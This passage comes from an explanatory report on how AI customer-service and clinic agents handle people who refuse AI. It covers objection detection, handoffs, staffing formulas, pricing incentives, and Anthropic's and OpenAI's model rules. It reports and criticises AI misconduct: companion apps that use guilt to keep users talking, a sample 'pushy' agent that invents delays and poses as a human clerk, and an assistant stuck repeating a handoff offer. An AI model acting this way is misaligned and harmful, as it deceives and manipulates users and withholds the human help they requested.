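If missing an objection is as bad as a false alarm, the system should act when the probability that the person is objecting is above 50%. If missing an objection is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%.

The classifier in the example above could also be set more strictly or more loosely. At the strict setting, it finds 75% of objections and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations, while at the loose setting it finds 97% and wrongly flags 12%.

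| Threshold | Objections found | Objections missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 450 | 150 | 94 | 83% |
| Middle | 540 | 60 | 470 | 53% |
| Loose | 582 | 18 | 1,128 | 34% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds 90 more objections and adds 376 false alarms, about 4 for each extra objection. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one finds another 42 and adds 658 false alarms, about 16 for each. The middle setting is therefore the best of the three if a missed objection is between roughly 4 and 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The strict setting has the highest share of correct flags, but it misses a quarter of the people who object.

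How much time a false alarm wastes depends on what the system does next. If every flag sends the caller to a human for six minutes, 470 false alarms take up 47 hours of staff time. If a flag only prompts a five-second question about whether the caller would like to speak to a person, the same 470 take up about 40 minutes of callers' time in total. The supplier can therefore set two thresholds, a high one for starting a handoff and a much lower one for asking.

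The harm from a missed objection is harder to quantify than the harm from a false alarm, and most of it falls on the caller. False alarms increase the supplier's wage bill and lower its containment rate, but a missed objection may cost it nothing. A call centre manager who sets the threshold by budget alone will probably set it too high. Somebody who isn't responsible for that budget should decide how much worse a missed objection is than a false alarm, and write the ratio down so that others can challenge it. The supplier will also have to read some unflagged conversations, because counting flags won't reveal the 60 missed objections.

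A high average detection rate can hide a high miss rate for one group of callers. Suppose 100 of the 600 objections come from callers with strong accents, and the classifier finds 60 of those and 480 of the other 500. It still finds 90% overall, but it misses 40% of objections from callers with strong accents and only 4% from everyone else. Lowering the threshold for everyone would help somewhat, but better transcription, or telling every caller about the zero key, would address the cause more directly.

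### How long a refusal lasts

A refusal should last at least until the person has finished their current business. If the woman asks for a human and the line drops, she shouldn't have to ask again when she calls back. A clerk who transfers her to another department shouldn't send her back to the voice agent either.

It is less clear whether a refusal applies to future calls. A customer who says "I want a person" while arguing about a bill may want one only for that problem, and might happily give the AI a meter reading later. "Never put me through to that thing again" is plainly meant to last. When it is unclear, the human who takes the call can ask at the end whether she would like a person in future too. By then she has had the help she wanted, so the question puts no pressure on her.

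The rules on automated calls are a useful precedent for lasting refusals. Under the FCC's 2024 order, people need to withdraw consent only once, and doing so by text also stops automated calls, because consent belongs to the person, not the channel. If someone asks to go on a company's own do-not-call list, the company must also honour that request for five years, according to Privacy World's *FCC Proposes Amendments to TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2025). An energy supplier could likewise treat a customer's lasting refusal of its voice agent as covering its chat window. It should store the refusal under the customer's name as well as her phone number, since her husband may call from the same phone and prefer the AI.

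The FCC's time limit for honouring withdrawals of consent is a poor model for live conversations, because a voice agent can stop within seconds. The FCC first proposed 24 hours, then allowed up to ten business days after businesses objected. It is now asking whether to shorten this, and banking, consumer and debt-collection groups have suggested seven in a joint letter. A limit of a few days might be reasonable for a clinic that has to get a vendor to delete a recording.

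People should be able to reverse a refusal as easily as they made it, by telling a member of staff, changing a setting in their account or choosing the AI on a call. A single exception shouldn't cancel the refusal. If the caller uses the voice agent one evening because the human queue is an hour long, that is little evidence that her preference has changed. The supplier can ask her again occasionally, perhaps when her contract is up for renewal, but asking on every call would wear her down.

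When the clinic's scribe gains a new function, the clinic has to ask patients who consented again, but earlier refusals still stand. If a patient refused, the doctor may tell him what has changed, especially if he objected to a vendor that the clinic no longer uses, but the scribe stays off until the patient says otherwise.

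## What the AI should say and do next

When the woman with the wrong bill says "I want a person", the voice agent should stop working on the bill and start getting her one. Its reply has five steps:

1. Acknowledge the request in a few words.
2. Stop the function that she refused.
3. Say what she can have instead, and how long it will take.
4. Ask only what the transfer needs.
5. Start the transfer.

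The AI can say all this aloud in less than ten seconds: "Sure, I'll get you a person. The wait is about eight minutes. Is it about a bill or something else?"

The AI should acknowledge the refusal briefly, because someone who has just refused to talk to a machine is unlikely to want sympathy from it. In the simulated conversations that Deng and colleagues studied, chatbots generally stayed polite but often became repetitive or moralising. The researchers also cite work in which sympathetic wording made a chatbot seem warmer but less sincere.

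The scope of the refusal determines what the agent has to stop. If the caller wants a person, the agent stops discussing the bill but still has to arrange the transfer. If she refuses only the recording, the agent turns it off, tells her so and carries on with the bill. It should also tell her what will happen to the part it has already recorded.

The agent should base its estimate of the waiting time on the actual queue, because "shortly" doesn't help the caller decide whether to hold. If the office is closed, the agent should say when it opens and offer to have someone call her back.

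In the fourth step, the agent should ask a question only if the transfer could go wrong without the answer. Suppose one call in five reaches the wrong department when the agent doesn't ask, and each of those callers then waits another eight minutes. Skipping the question adds an average of 96 seconds per caller, while asking it takes about five. If the caller ignores the question, the agent should put her in the general queue. The agent shouldn't ask for her account number, because the human can do that.

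A language model can produce the sentence "I'm transferring you now" without transferring the call. To transfer it, the model has to send the phone system a separate command, known as a *tool call*, which returns a result. Whoever builds the agent should make sure it announces the transfer only after that result confirms it. If the transfer fails, the agent should say so and give her a number she can ring herself.

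A doctor can follow the same steps when a patient refuses AI: "That's fine. I've turned the scribe off. I'll type the notes, so we may run a few minutes over. Is there anything else you'd like me to do without AI?"

### What the AI must not do

The agent must not make the person give a reason, which may be private, before it transfers them to a human. It also should not keep offering to help. Each offer forces the person to refuse again, and those who give in first will often be those who find the conversation hardest, such as someone with a stammer or limited English.

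The AI must not invent delays by overstating the queue or pretending to look something up. It must not try to make her feel guilty, even mildly, with lines such as "I was really hoping I could help you today." It also must not pretend to be human. If it puts her through to "Sam in billing", and Sam is a second AI with a different voice, it has lied to her and has not acted on her refusal. If Sam admits to being an AI, the transfer is no longer a lie, but she still hasn't reached a person.

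There is good evidence that some AI products keep people talking when they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner. The apps responded to about 37% of the goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments with about 3,300 US adults, the most effective tactics produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as an ordinary farewell. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

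These figures don't show how often a customer service agent would do the same. A companion app usually gains from longer conversations, whereas an energy supplier wants short ones that don't involve its staff. Companion app users also chose the app and may feel attached to the character, so guilt probably works better there than on a billing line. A billing agent seems more likely to ignore the request or tempt the customer with a quick solution: "Before you go, I think I've found your refund."

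The finding about anger applies better here. A caller who stays on the line may be staying to argue, so a supplier shouldn't take a longer call as a sign that she has changed her mind.

### One more offer when the wait is long

Suppose the queue for a human is forty minutes long. It is disputed whether the agent may then offer its own help once more.

One offer may be justified because she may not have known about the wait when she refused. Experiments by Kagan and colleagues suggest that people who ask for a person are often partly guessing which route is quicker, and hearing about a forty-minute queue could change her guess. If she only needs a copy of her bill, the AI can email it in thirty seconds, and she would be justifiably annoyed to learn this from a human after waiting forty minutes.

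The argument against a second offer is that she has already answered. The company saves money if she accepts, and it also decides how many people answer its phones. If a long queue allows it to offer again, it can lengthen the queue by cutting staff. A confident caller can easily refuse twice, but someone who is elderly or hard of hearing may accept because refusing again is tiring. The FCC's 2024 rule on text messages likewise barred companies from using a clarifying question to change someone's mind. A ban is also easier to check, because an inspector reading a transcript can tell whether the agent made an offer more easily than whether the offer was fair.

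The case against is stronger for most calls. A caller who has heard the sample opening already knows that the wait is about eight minutes, so if that hasn't changed, a second offer tells her nothing new. It is information, and not pressure, only under these conditions:

- The wait is much longer than she knew when she refused.
- She is already in the queue and keeps her place whatever she answers.
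- The agent names a particular task that it can actually do.
- It also mentions any option that avoids the AI, such as a call back from a person.
- It makes the offer once and treats silence as a no.
- She has not refused AI as such, for example by saying "no AI".

An agent that meets these conditions might say, "You're in the queue, but the wait is now about forty minutes. Someone can ring you back this afternoon instead. I can also email you a copy of your bill while you wait. If you'd rather hold, you don't need to say anything." Saying "It's forty minutes, but I can sort this out right now!" would promise a result that the agent may not deliver.

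The supplier should decide in advance what counts as a long wait. Fifteen minutes would be reasonable, since it is the limit in California's AB 1609. A supplier that can't guarantee all six conditions should leave the offer out. The caller will lose little if a human can call her back.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of their models

The energy supplier probably didn't build the language model behind its voice agent. Two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including limits on what a deployer can make an agent do.

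Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mainly on the judgement of the company's Claude models, giving them considerations to weigh and only a few absolute rules. Anthropic calls those whose instructions Claude acts on "principals". They are Anthropic, the *operators* who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. The energy supplier, or the firm that built its agent, is the operator, and the caller is the user.

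The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its other system-level instructions, then those of the *developer* (OpenAI's word for an operator), and then those of the user. Guidelines that context alone can override come last.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found that the order of authority was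 fundamentally unchanged.

| Question | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the deployer restrict what the AI does for a user? | Yes, though some protections for users always apply | Yes, within OpenAI's own rules |
| Must the AI tell users what it can't help with? | Yes, even if it can't say why | Generally yes, with exceptions for confidential information |
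| May it claim to be human? | Never to someone who sincerely wants to know | Not by default, but a developer can explicitly override the honesty rule it comes under |
| May it pressure users? | It may not manipulate them against their interests, for instance with false urgency or threats | OpenAI rules out use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy |
| Must a human be available? | The deployer decides | The deployer decides |

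Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule that Claude must not deny being an AI. The rule applies even when Claude is playing another character, so a supplier can call its agent "Sam", but Sam must answer truthfully when a caller asks whether it is a robot.

OpenAI's rule against lying was a default that a developer could override with an explicit instruction. In the company's example, a developer tells a bot called Fred to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4. The example covers lying about which AI the user is talking to, but not whether Fred could claim to be a person. OpenAI warns that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies. The law may forbid it too, as AB 1609 does for large businesses in California.

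Neither document appears to contain a rule written for a person who refuses to deal with AI. The closest is the duty to tell users what the AI can't help with, which Anthropic justifies by their need to "seek assistance elsewhere". A caller whose agent can't transfer her will then at least know to try another route, though the duty doesn't require the supplier to provide one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. A model that pretends it can transfer calls would presumably violate that section.

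In passages of the newest Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks its models to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information", but not to treat a prediction about the user as "a decision the user has already made". When offering further help, an agent could therefore tell the caller about the forty-minute queue, but it could not carry on with her bill on the assumption that she would prefer the AI if she thought about it. OpenAI wrote this about models' judgement in general, so applying it to refusals takes some interpretation. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases.

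OpenAI also published an example that resembles the fifteen-year-old's AI tutor. In it, the developer tells the model to give a ninth-grade student hints instead of the full solution. When the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model is supposed to keep giving hints. This is sensible, because a student learns little from a tutor who hands over every answer. But a student who types that she doesn't want to use the tutor is making a different request, and a model that has learned from this example might mistake it for another attempt to avoid the work.

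OpenAI and Anthropic mainly have in mind people who type or speak to the AI, which the man whose doctor uses an ambient scribe does not do. If the clinic's scribe runs on an OpenAI model, he is not the user, and the audio is material for the model to process. Under the Model Spec, such material has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. So if he says "turn that off", the model may write his words in the note. Anthropic asks Claude to treat people outside its group of principals with decency and care, but that doesn't give them control of it. The clinic therefore needs a doctor who will stop the recording when asked, or separate software that detects such requests and pauses it.

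OpenAI defends the latitude it gives developers partly by arguing that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That is fair for an app people can delete. The argument is weaker for an energy supplier, whose customers rarely choose it for its phone line, and it hardly applies to a school or the only hospital in town.

### When the instructions say "do not transfer"

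A deployer may have an innocent reason for telling the AI not to transfer people, such as the office being closed or the AI having no connection to the phone system. Another deployer may want fewer calls to reach its staff. The AI usually can't tell which reason applies.

In either case, the AI can follow the instruction and still be honest. It shouldn't secretly route the call to a department the supplier told it not to use, because a deployer must be able to rely on the limits it sets. But it should tell the caller that it can't put her through, stop trying to solve the problem, and mention any other way to reach a person: "I can't transfer you from this line. You can reach our staff on the number at the top of your bill, from eight to six on weekdays." If the supplier has forbidden it to give that number, it should still tell her that it can't help her reach a person, so she doesn't waste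 more time on the call.

The deployer might instead instruct the AI to say "All our agents are busy" when twenty of them are free. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse, because the lie works against the caller's interests and she would object to it. The October 2025 Model Spec is less protective, because an explicit instruction can override the default against lying. A deployer that uses an OpenAI model therefore needs its own rule against false statements about waiting times, and should check the AI's instructions for such statements before launch.

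A third kind of instruction sets a condition, such as "Transfer only after the customer has tried two solutions." The AI can eventually honour the request, but the caller has to meet the condition first. The AI should tell her about the condition so that she can decide whether to continue or to hang up and write a letter. For a large company in California, the instruction probably also breaks AB 1609. The AI can't be expected to apply that law reliably, because it may not know the company's revenue or where the customer's account is. The supplier is responsible for the instruction.

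If the caller mentions that she smells gas, the agent should immediately give her the emergency number and tell her to leave the building, regardless of any other instructions, including those about transfers. Anthropic requires Claude to give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and any deployer should write the same rule into its own instructions.

An honest "I can't" may lower the deployer's satisfaction scores. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 participants to rate an AI's replies to 18 questions. Some replies were correct, some were false, and in most groups some were refusals to answer. Participants preferred the correct answers but liked the false ones better than the refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate.

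The study concerned factual questions, and none of its participants were waiting for a human. Still, it suggests that callers might rate "Someone will ring you within the hour" above "I can't transfer you", even if nobody will ring. A supplier that adjusts its agent to raise these scores could inadvertently teach it to make false promises. Nahar and colleagues also found that explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Better wording is unlikely to make up for missing staff if the agent has to refuse every caller who wants a person.

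### A good reply

In this conversation the agent has just given its opening and asked what the call is about. The caller says, "I want a person."

"Sure, I'll get you one," the agent replies. This shows that it heard her, and it doesn't ask why or apologise for being an AI.

The agent tells her again, "The wait is about eight minutes," because the queue may have changed since the call began. It doesn't then offer to help.

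The agent asks, "Is it about a bill or something else?" The supplier has separate teams, so her answer determines which queue she joins. "A bill," she says. She doesn't explain what is wrong with it, and the agent doesn't ask.

The AI then says, "Thanks. You're in the queue for billing now." The phone system has already confirmed that she is in the queue, so the statement is true.

While the caller waits for a person, the AI can say, "I'll stay quiet until someone picks up. If we get cut off, they'll ring you back on this number." She then knows what the silence means and doesn't have to worry about losing her place. The promise is useful only if the supplier's staff do ring back.

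### A pushy reply

Here the caller asks for a person again after every reply, and the real wait is eight minutes.

| The agent's words | What is wrong with them |
|---|---|
| "I'd be happy to help with that! What's going on with your bill?" | The tone is friendly, but the agent has ignored her request. A manager who skims the transcript might not notice. |
| "I can fix most billing problems faster than my colleagues can. Shall we give it a go?" | She has now asked twice. The claim may be false, and "my colleagues" suggests that the agent is a member of staff. |
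| "Can I ask why you'd rather not talk to me? I'm only trying to help." | The agent asks for a reason before it will do anything, and the second sentence is meant to make her feel rude. |
| "I can transfer you, but people are waiting over an hour today." | This is a false delay. She might well give up here, and the supplier would count the call as contained. |
| "OK, putting you through. Hello, this is Sam in billing, how can I help?" | Sam is the same AI with another voice. She now believes that she has reached a human and may tell Sam things she would not have told a machine. |

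Only the last two replies contain outright lies about the transfer. A supplier that checked its agent only for false statements could miss the first and third replies, which delay her just as effectively.

### A transfer that comes too soon

This caller has used the agent willingly for two minutes and asked why her bill is $240. The agent tells her, "Your balance reflects a catch-up adjustment following a series of estimated reads." The answer is accurate, but few customers would understand it.

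"That makes no sense," she says. "Can someone explain it in plain English?" She is annoyed with the explanation. "Someone" might mean a human, but people also say it when they would take an answer from anybody.

The agent says, "I understand you'd like to speak to a person. I'm transferring you now." It has treated a possible objection as a refusal, without mentioning the wait or giving her a chance to correct it. Eight minutes later, a clerk gives her a two-sentence answer that the agent could have given immediately.

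A better reply would have been, "Sorry, that wasn't clear. We guessed your last three meter readings, and the guesses were too low, so this bill makes up the difference. Does that answer it, or would you like a person?" This gives her the explanation she most likely wanted. The question at the end takes a few seconds and lets her ask for a human if that's what she meant. She hasn't refused the AI, so explaining the bill again puts no pressure on her. If she then says "a person", the agent should transfer her without explaining the bill any further.

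## Handing the person to a human

The handoff is complete only when a particular human has accepted the person's case and the AI has left the conversation. A caller who hears "You're in the queue for billing now", for example, has not reached anyone yet.

Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes a handoff that was offered but never happened. Hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account, and she asked the company for help. Its AI assistant said it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a human. When she typed "Yes", the assistant repeated the offer word for word. She accepted four times without reaching anyone. She spent two weeks chasing her $125, and PayPal returned it only after Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted the company.

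Better detection of objections would not have helped Pollick, because the assistant had already offered her a human. Elliott doesn't give the technical cause. Pollick's "Yes" may never have started a transfer, or the transfer may have failed and sent the assistant back a step. Either way, the loop would have ended if the AI were barred from repeating the offer after someone accepts it and no human arrives. The AI should instead give the person another route, and the system should alert a member of staff to contact them.

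### The steps of a handoff

The supplier first has to choose who takes the call. If the next free clerk can't change a bill, he will only transfer her again. Elliott argues that customers should reach someone with the authority to make a decision. One of his readers spends five to ten minutes answering prompts to reach a person and usually gets voicemail.

The AI then states the wait. If it grows, a recorded message can tell the caller without involving the AI again.

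Next, the system gives the clerk the caller's account, the subject of the call, anything the AI has already tried, and the fact that she asked for a person. How much more the clerk should receive depends on what the caller has refused.

Somebody then has to accept the case. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a technical standard for recording work that people and AI share. The standard records the proposal of a handoff and its acceptance as separate events, so the supplier can see whether anybody took the case. The energy supplier could have clerks press a key to accept a call. If nobody pressed it within 30 seconds, the system would offer the call to someone else and the caller would keep her place. The supplier could also use the record to measure its transfer times.

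A clerk can accept a case without understanding it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) suggests testing a handover by asking the receiving team to explain the work and identify what is unresolved. It notes that Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and Intercom's agent, Fin, can pass on a summary, but neither product tests whether the human has understood it. A full test would take longer than most billing calls, but the clerk can open with "I can see it's about a bill, and that you asked for a person. Is that right?" and let the customer correct any mistake.

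Finally, the AI withdraws. The system has to cut off its access to the audio, because otherwise the software could stop speaking but still hear the call.

### Transferring before the caller is angry

There is good evidence that a late handoff is hard to recover from. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment covering 680,676 customer service chats in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI that handled some standard requests. The researchers compared chats that workers took over from the AI with similar chats that humans handled from the start.

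| Why the worker took over | Length of chat | Rating out of 5 | Customers who made contact again within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request was beyond the AI's abilities | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software detected frustration or scepticism | 40.8% longer | 0.928 lower | 6 percentage points more |
| The worker decided to step in | 9.5% longer | 0.524 lower | 3.2 points fewer, though the evidence is weak |

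Workers who took over from the AI after the software detected frustration replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because these conversations seemed beyond saving. The software also tended to flag frustration late in the chat.

The experiment did not randomise the reason for the takeover, so frustrated customers may have had harder problems. It also didn't look separately at people who objected to AI. Still, an AI agent that transfers a caller to a clerk the first time she says "I want a person" has less chance to make her angry.

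### Four routes to a human

| Route | How it works | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm handoff | A human receives and accepts the case before the AI leaves | Complicated or upsetting problems | The clerk needs time to read the case |
| Plain transfer | The AI puts the person in a queue and leaves at once | Short requests, or people who want nothing more to do with the AI | The person has to explain everything, and nobody may notice if the line drops |
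| Callback | A human rings at an agreed time | Long queues and closed offices | The person may miss the call |
| Written channel | A human answers a letter, email or message | People who can't easily phone, or disputes that need a record | It is slow, and staff may use AI to draft the answer |

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, found in a survey that customers strongly disliked plain transfers, which the industry calls "cold", and generally preferred warm handoffs even when these meant a longer wait. A warm handoff between two human clerks is expensive because it occupies both of them. An AI can wait with the caller at almost no cost, so a deployer has less excuse for a cold handoff.

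While someone who has refused the AI waits for a human, the system should only hold her place in the queue and detect if the call drops.

If the supplier offers a callback, a human has to make it. If the voice agent rings the customer first to "confirm a few details", the supplier has ignored her refusal. She also needs a time she can plan around, such as between two and three o'clock, and a second attempt if she misses the first. One of Elliott's readers complained of staff who ask for his phone number but can't call him back.

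A written channel needs a similar promise. If the customer writes because she doesn't want AI, a member of staff should write the reply.

### What the human may receive from the AI

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) recommends giving the human who takes over a full, readable summary so that users never have to repeat themselves. This is sensible for most callers, although Xu's prototype barely tested it, making only three handoffs in 517 runs. It is less obviously right for a caller who has refused AI, because an AI would still be describing her problem to the person she asked for.

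A summary saves her from having to start again. She may not mind one, since she told the AI about her bill before she refused and may have objected only to talking to it. But she may have asked for a person because the AI misunderstood her, and then the summary would pass on the misunderstanding. A clerk who reads "customer disputes a valid charge" will probably begin the call doubting her, and she won't know why.

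A reasonable default is to give the clerk her own words without the AI's account of them. The supplier can offer four options:

| Option | What the clerk has | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | Her place in the queue, the subject if she gave it, and the fact that she asked for a person | She refused at the start, or said "no AI" |
| Her own words | The above, plus a transcript | She explained her problem to the AI before asking for a person |
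| AI summary | The above, plus a summary labelled as the AI's | She agrees to it |
| AI assistance | Software that listens to the call and suggests replies | She agrees to it after the clerk explains what it does |

On a phone call, AI also produces the transcript, so if someone says "no AI", the clerk should start over with her, even if she has already talked for five minutes. He should not read the summary without first asking whether she minds, because it may shape his view of her before she can object.

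The clerk should tell her whether he has seen what she said earlier. He might say, "I can see what you told the AI, but it isn't on this call," or "I haven't seen anything you said earlier, so could you start from the beginning?" If she would rather not repeat herself, he can offer the summary.

AI assistance is easy to overlook because the caller hears only a human voice. Neither Article 50(1) nor AB 1609 prevents the clerk from using AI, so the supplier needs its own rule and a switch on the clerk's screen to turn the AI off. If the clerk relies on the software, he should say so: "I use an AI tool to look up tariffs. I can do it by hand, but it'll take a few minutes longer."

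The same options work in a clinic where an AI asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment. If a patient refuses to continue with the AI halfway through, the nurse can read his typed answers or ask the questions again herself.

### How many staff the human route needs

A handoff works only if a human is free to take the call. Call centres often plan staffing with a formula called *Erlang C*, which estimates how many callers will have to wait. Suppose the supplier's voice agent handles 600 conversations an hour, 8% of callers ask for a human, and each of those calls takes a clerk ten minutes.

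| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* | Requests for a human per hour | 600 × 8% = 48 |
| *h* | Average length of a call with a clerk | 10 minutes, or 1/6 of an hour |
| *a* | Workload, *λ* × *h*, which is the average number of clerks the calls would keep busy | 48 × 1/6 = 8 |
| *c* | Number of clerks on duty | 9 or 10 |
| *t* | The wait that the supplier wants to avoid exceeding | 15 minutes |
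| *C* | Probability that a caller has to wait at all | Calculated below |

The formula is

*C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

where

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *aᶜ⁻¹*/(*c* − 1)!

*X* = (*aᶜ*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. *S* represents the situations in which at least one clerk is free, and *X* those in which all of them are busy. *C* is therefore the share of the time that a new caller would find everyone busy. The share of callers who wait longer than *t* is

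*C* × *e*^(−(*c* − *a*) × *t*/*h*)

where *e* is about 2.718, and *t* and *h* are in the same units.

With nine clerks, *S* is about 1,766 and *X* about 3,329, so *C* is 0.65. The second formula multiplies this by *e*^(−1.5), or 0.22, which gives 15%.

| Clerks | Callers who wait at all | Average wait | Callers who wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 65% | 6.5 minutes | 15% |
| 10 | 41% | 2 minutes | 2% |
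| 11 | 24% | 50 seconds | 0.3% |

The tenth clerk makes a large difference because calls keep eight clerks busy on average. With only nine, a short burst of requests creates a queue that takes a long time to clear. Call length matters for the same reason. If calls took 11 minutes instead of ten, the share of callers waiting over 15 minutes with ten clerks would rise from 2% to 12%. A caller who has to repeat her whole story could easily add that minute, so a supplier that offers a fresh start has to allow for longer calls.

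Now suppose requests double to 16%, perhaps because the agent has begun telling callers clearly that they can ask for a person. That makes 96 requests an hour, and ten clerks can handle only 60. The queue grows by 36 people an hour, so after two hours a new caller has 72 people ahead of her and waits more than an hour. The supplier would need 18 clerks to bring the share waiting over 15 minutes back down to about 3%.

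Callbacks would not solve this. They move calls from a busy hour to a quiet one, which helps with a Monday morning rush, but here every hour adds 36 more people to call back, and after an eight-hour day the supplier would have 288.

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average, that their lengths vary widely, and that nobody hangs up. Callers do hang up, so queues are often shorter than the formula predicts. A supplier shouldn't count a queue shortened by hang-ups as good service.

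### Nights and small organisations

If a caller asks for a person at two in the morning, the agent should offer a callback at a definite time. To arrange it, the agent needs only her number and the subject of the call. A caller who doesn't want to give even these to an AI should be able to leave an ordinary voicemail.

Someone then has to find her request in the morning. Shahid and colleagues describe a support manager who starts work at 03:00, as a team on another continent finishes, and spends 20 minutes piecing together the night's events from a 200-message thread. They suggest that the outgoing manager attach a note to each open case and propose the handoff to the next shift. The example is invented, but the supplier could do the same with overnight refusals, so that each is assigned to a named clerk by opening time.

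Live transfer is harder for a very small organisation. Suppose one person answers the phone and gets three ten-minute calls an hour. She is free half the time, yet by the same formula about 24% of callers would wait more than 15 minutes. No one can take calls while she eats or after she goes home. For her, a callback or an email address with a stated reply time is more realistic: "I run this business on my own. I'll ring you myself before six." She could also share an answering service with other small businesses.

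Shahid and colleagues describe a founder who runs a software company alone and lets an AI draft replies to customers, then approves or edits them. If a customer refuses AI, the founder should write that reply without the draft. This takes a few more minutes, but even a one-person company can manage it if few customers ask.

### Urgent callers when nobody is free

After a caller asks for a person, the supplier's agent may still:

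- give safety information, such as the emergency number for a gas leak
- ask once whether the call is an emergency, if emergencies are common on that line
- move her to the front of the queue
- tell her when staff will be available, and take a number for a callback

The AI must not use the emergency as a reason to go back to her bill. A clinic's agent likewise shouldn't start assessing the symptoms of a patient who has refused it. If he mentions chest pain, it should tell him to call an ambulance, and it should alert whoever is on duty. Emergency treatment of patients who cannot consent raises separate questions.

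Moving urgent callers to the front of the queue works well in a large call centre. When ten clerks are on ten-minute calls, one becomes free about every minute, so the next caller rarely waits long. A business owner who works alone might not be free for ten minutes or more. Any organisation that handles emergencies therefore needs an on-call person who can interrupt other work, or an arrangement with someone who can.

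Some callers who are not in danger still shouldn't wait in the ordinary queue. In another of Shahid and colleagues' examples, a driver reporting a collision mentions that he was on his way to his mother's funeral. The insurer's AI flags the bereavement, and a senior member of staff has to look at the claim within four hours, whatever the claim's value. Four hours is reasonable for an insurance claim but might be too long for someone like Pollick if thieves still had access to her account, so a deployer should set each limit by what could happen while the person waits.

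### Paying for AI by the resolution

A deployer can have enough clerks and still use an agent that is slow to transfer people, partly because of how vendors charge. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* explains that the company is paid only when its AI completes a task and usually charges nothing if the case goes to a human. Sierra says this aligns its incentives with those of its clients, but it doesn't align them with those of a caller who wants a person, because it gives Sierra a reason to build an agent that tries again to complete the task before transferring her.

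Intercom charges $0.99 for each chat or email conversation its Fin agent resolves, and generally nothing if the customer explicitly asks for a human (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*). At that price, the vendor would lose up to $47.52 an hour in fees if all 48 people an hour in the staffing example were transferred. The deployer saves 99 cents on each transfer but pays $4 for ten minutes of a clerk's time, at $24 an hour. Both companies are financially better off if the caller stays with the AI.

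Intercom also charges when a customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, because Fin counts the conversation as resolved even if she left in frustration. Transfers to a human are normally free, but a deployer can have Fin collect information from people who ask for one. If one of them then stops replying, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Someone who won't answer a machine's questions may do that, so a deployer should turn this setting off for people who have asked for a human. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it advises deployers to set rules for handing over frustrated customers.

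PYMNTS reported that Zendesk, another vendor, "no longer charges for conversations a human finishes". Zendesk's own pages show that this was not new. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, an earlier help page, already excluded every conversation that went to a human. Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has sorted conversations into tiers:

- In an *assisted escalation*, the AI helps but a human finishes the work. This doesn't use up the client's allowance.
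- In a *contained resolution*, the customer asks for nothing further, but an AI check doesn't confirm that the answer was satisfactory. This doesn't use up the allowance either.
- In a *verified resolution*, the customer doesn't follow up within 72 hours and the conversation passes the check. Only this tier counts against the allowance.

Zendesk is moving existing clients to the new prices in stages, with 30 days' notice.

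The change may affect managers more than bills. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the reported automation rate used to count only verified resolutions and now also counts contained ones. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 45 are verified, 25 are contained, 20 go to a human and 10 are only small talk. The old rate would be 45% and the new rate would be 70% for the same service. Some customers in the 25 contained conversations may have given up without asking for a human.

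Targets based on such rates can make it impossible to honour every request. If the supplier tells its call centre manager to reach a containment rate of 95%, only 30 of the 600 hourly conversations can go to a human. But 48 callers ask for one, so the manager can meet the target only if at least 18 of them don't get through. Xu calls it a common misconception that a high handoff rate means the AI has failed. The supplier could exclude callers who ask for a person and set the target for the other 552.

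The deployer could also change what it pays the vendor for. Sierra suggests charging per conversation, regardless of outcome, for agents that mainly greet and route people. A deployer could ask for the same terms whenever a caller requests a human, so that the vendor would earn as much from transferring her as from keeping her with the AI.

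## When the person may be unable to decide
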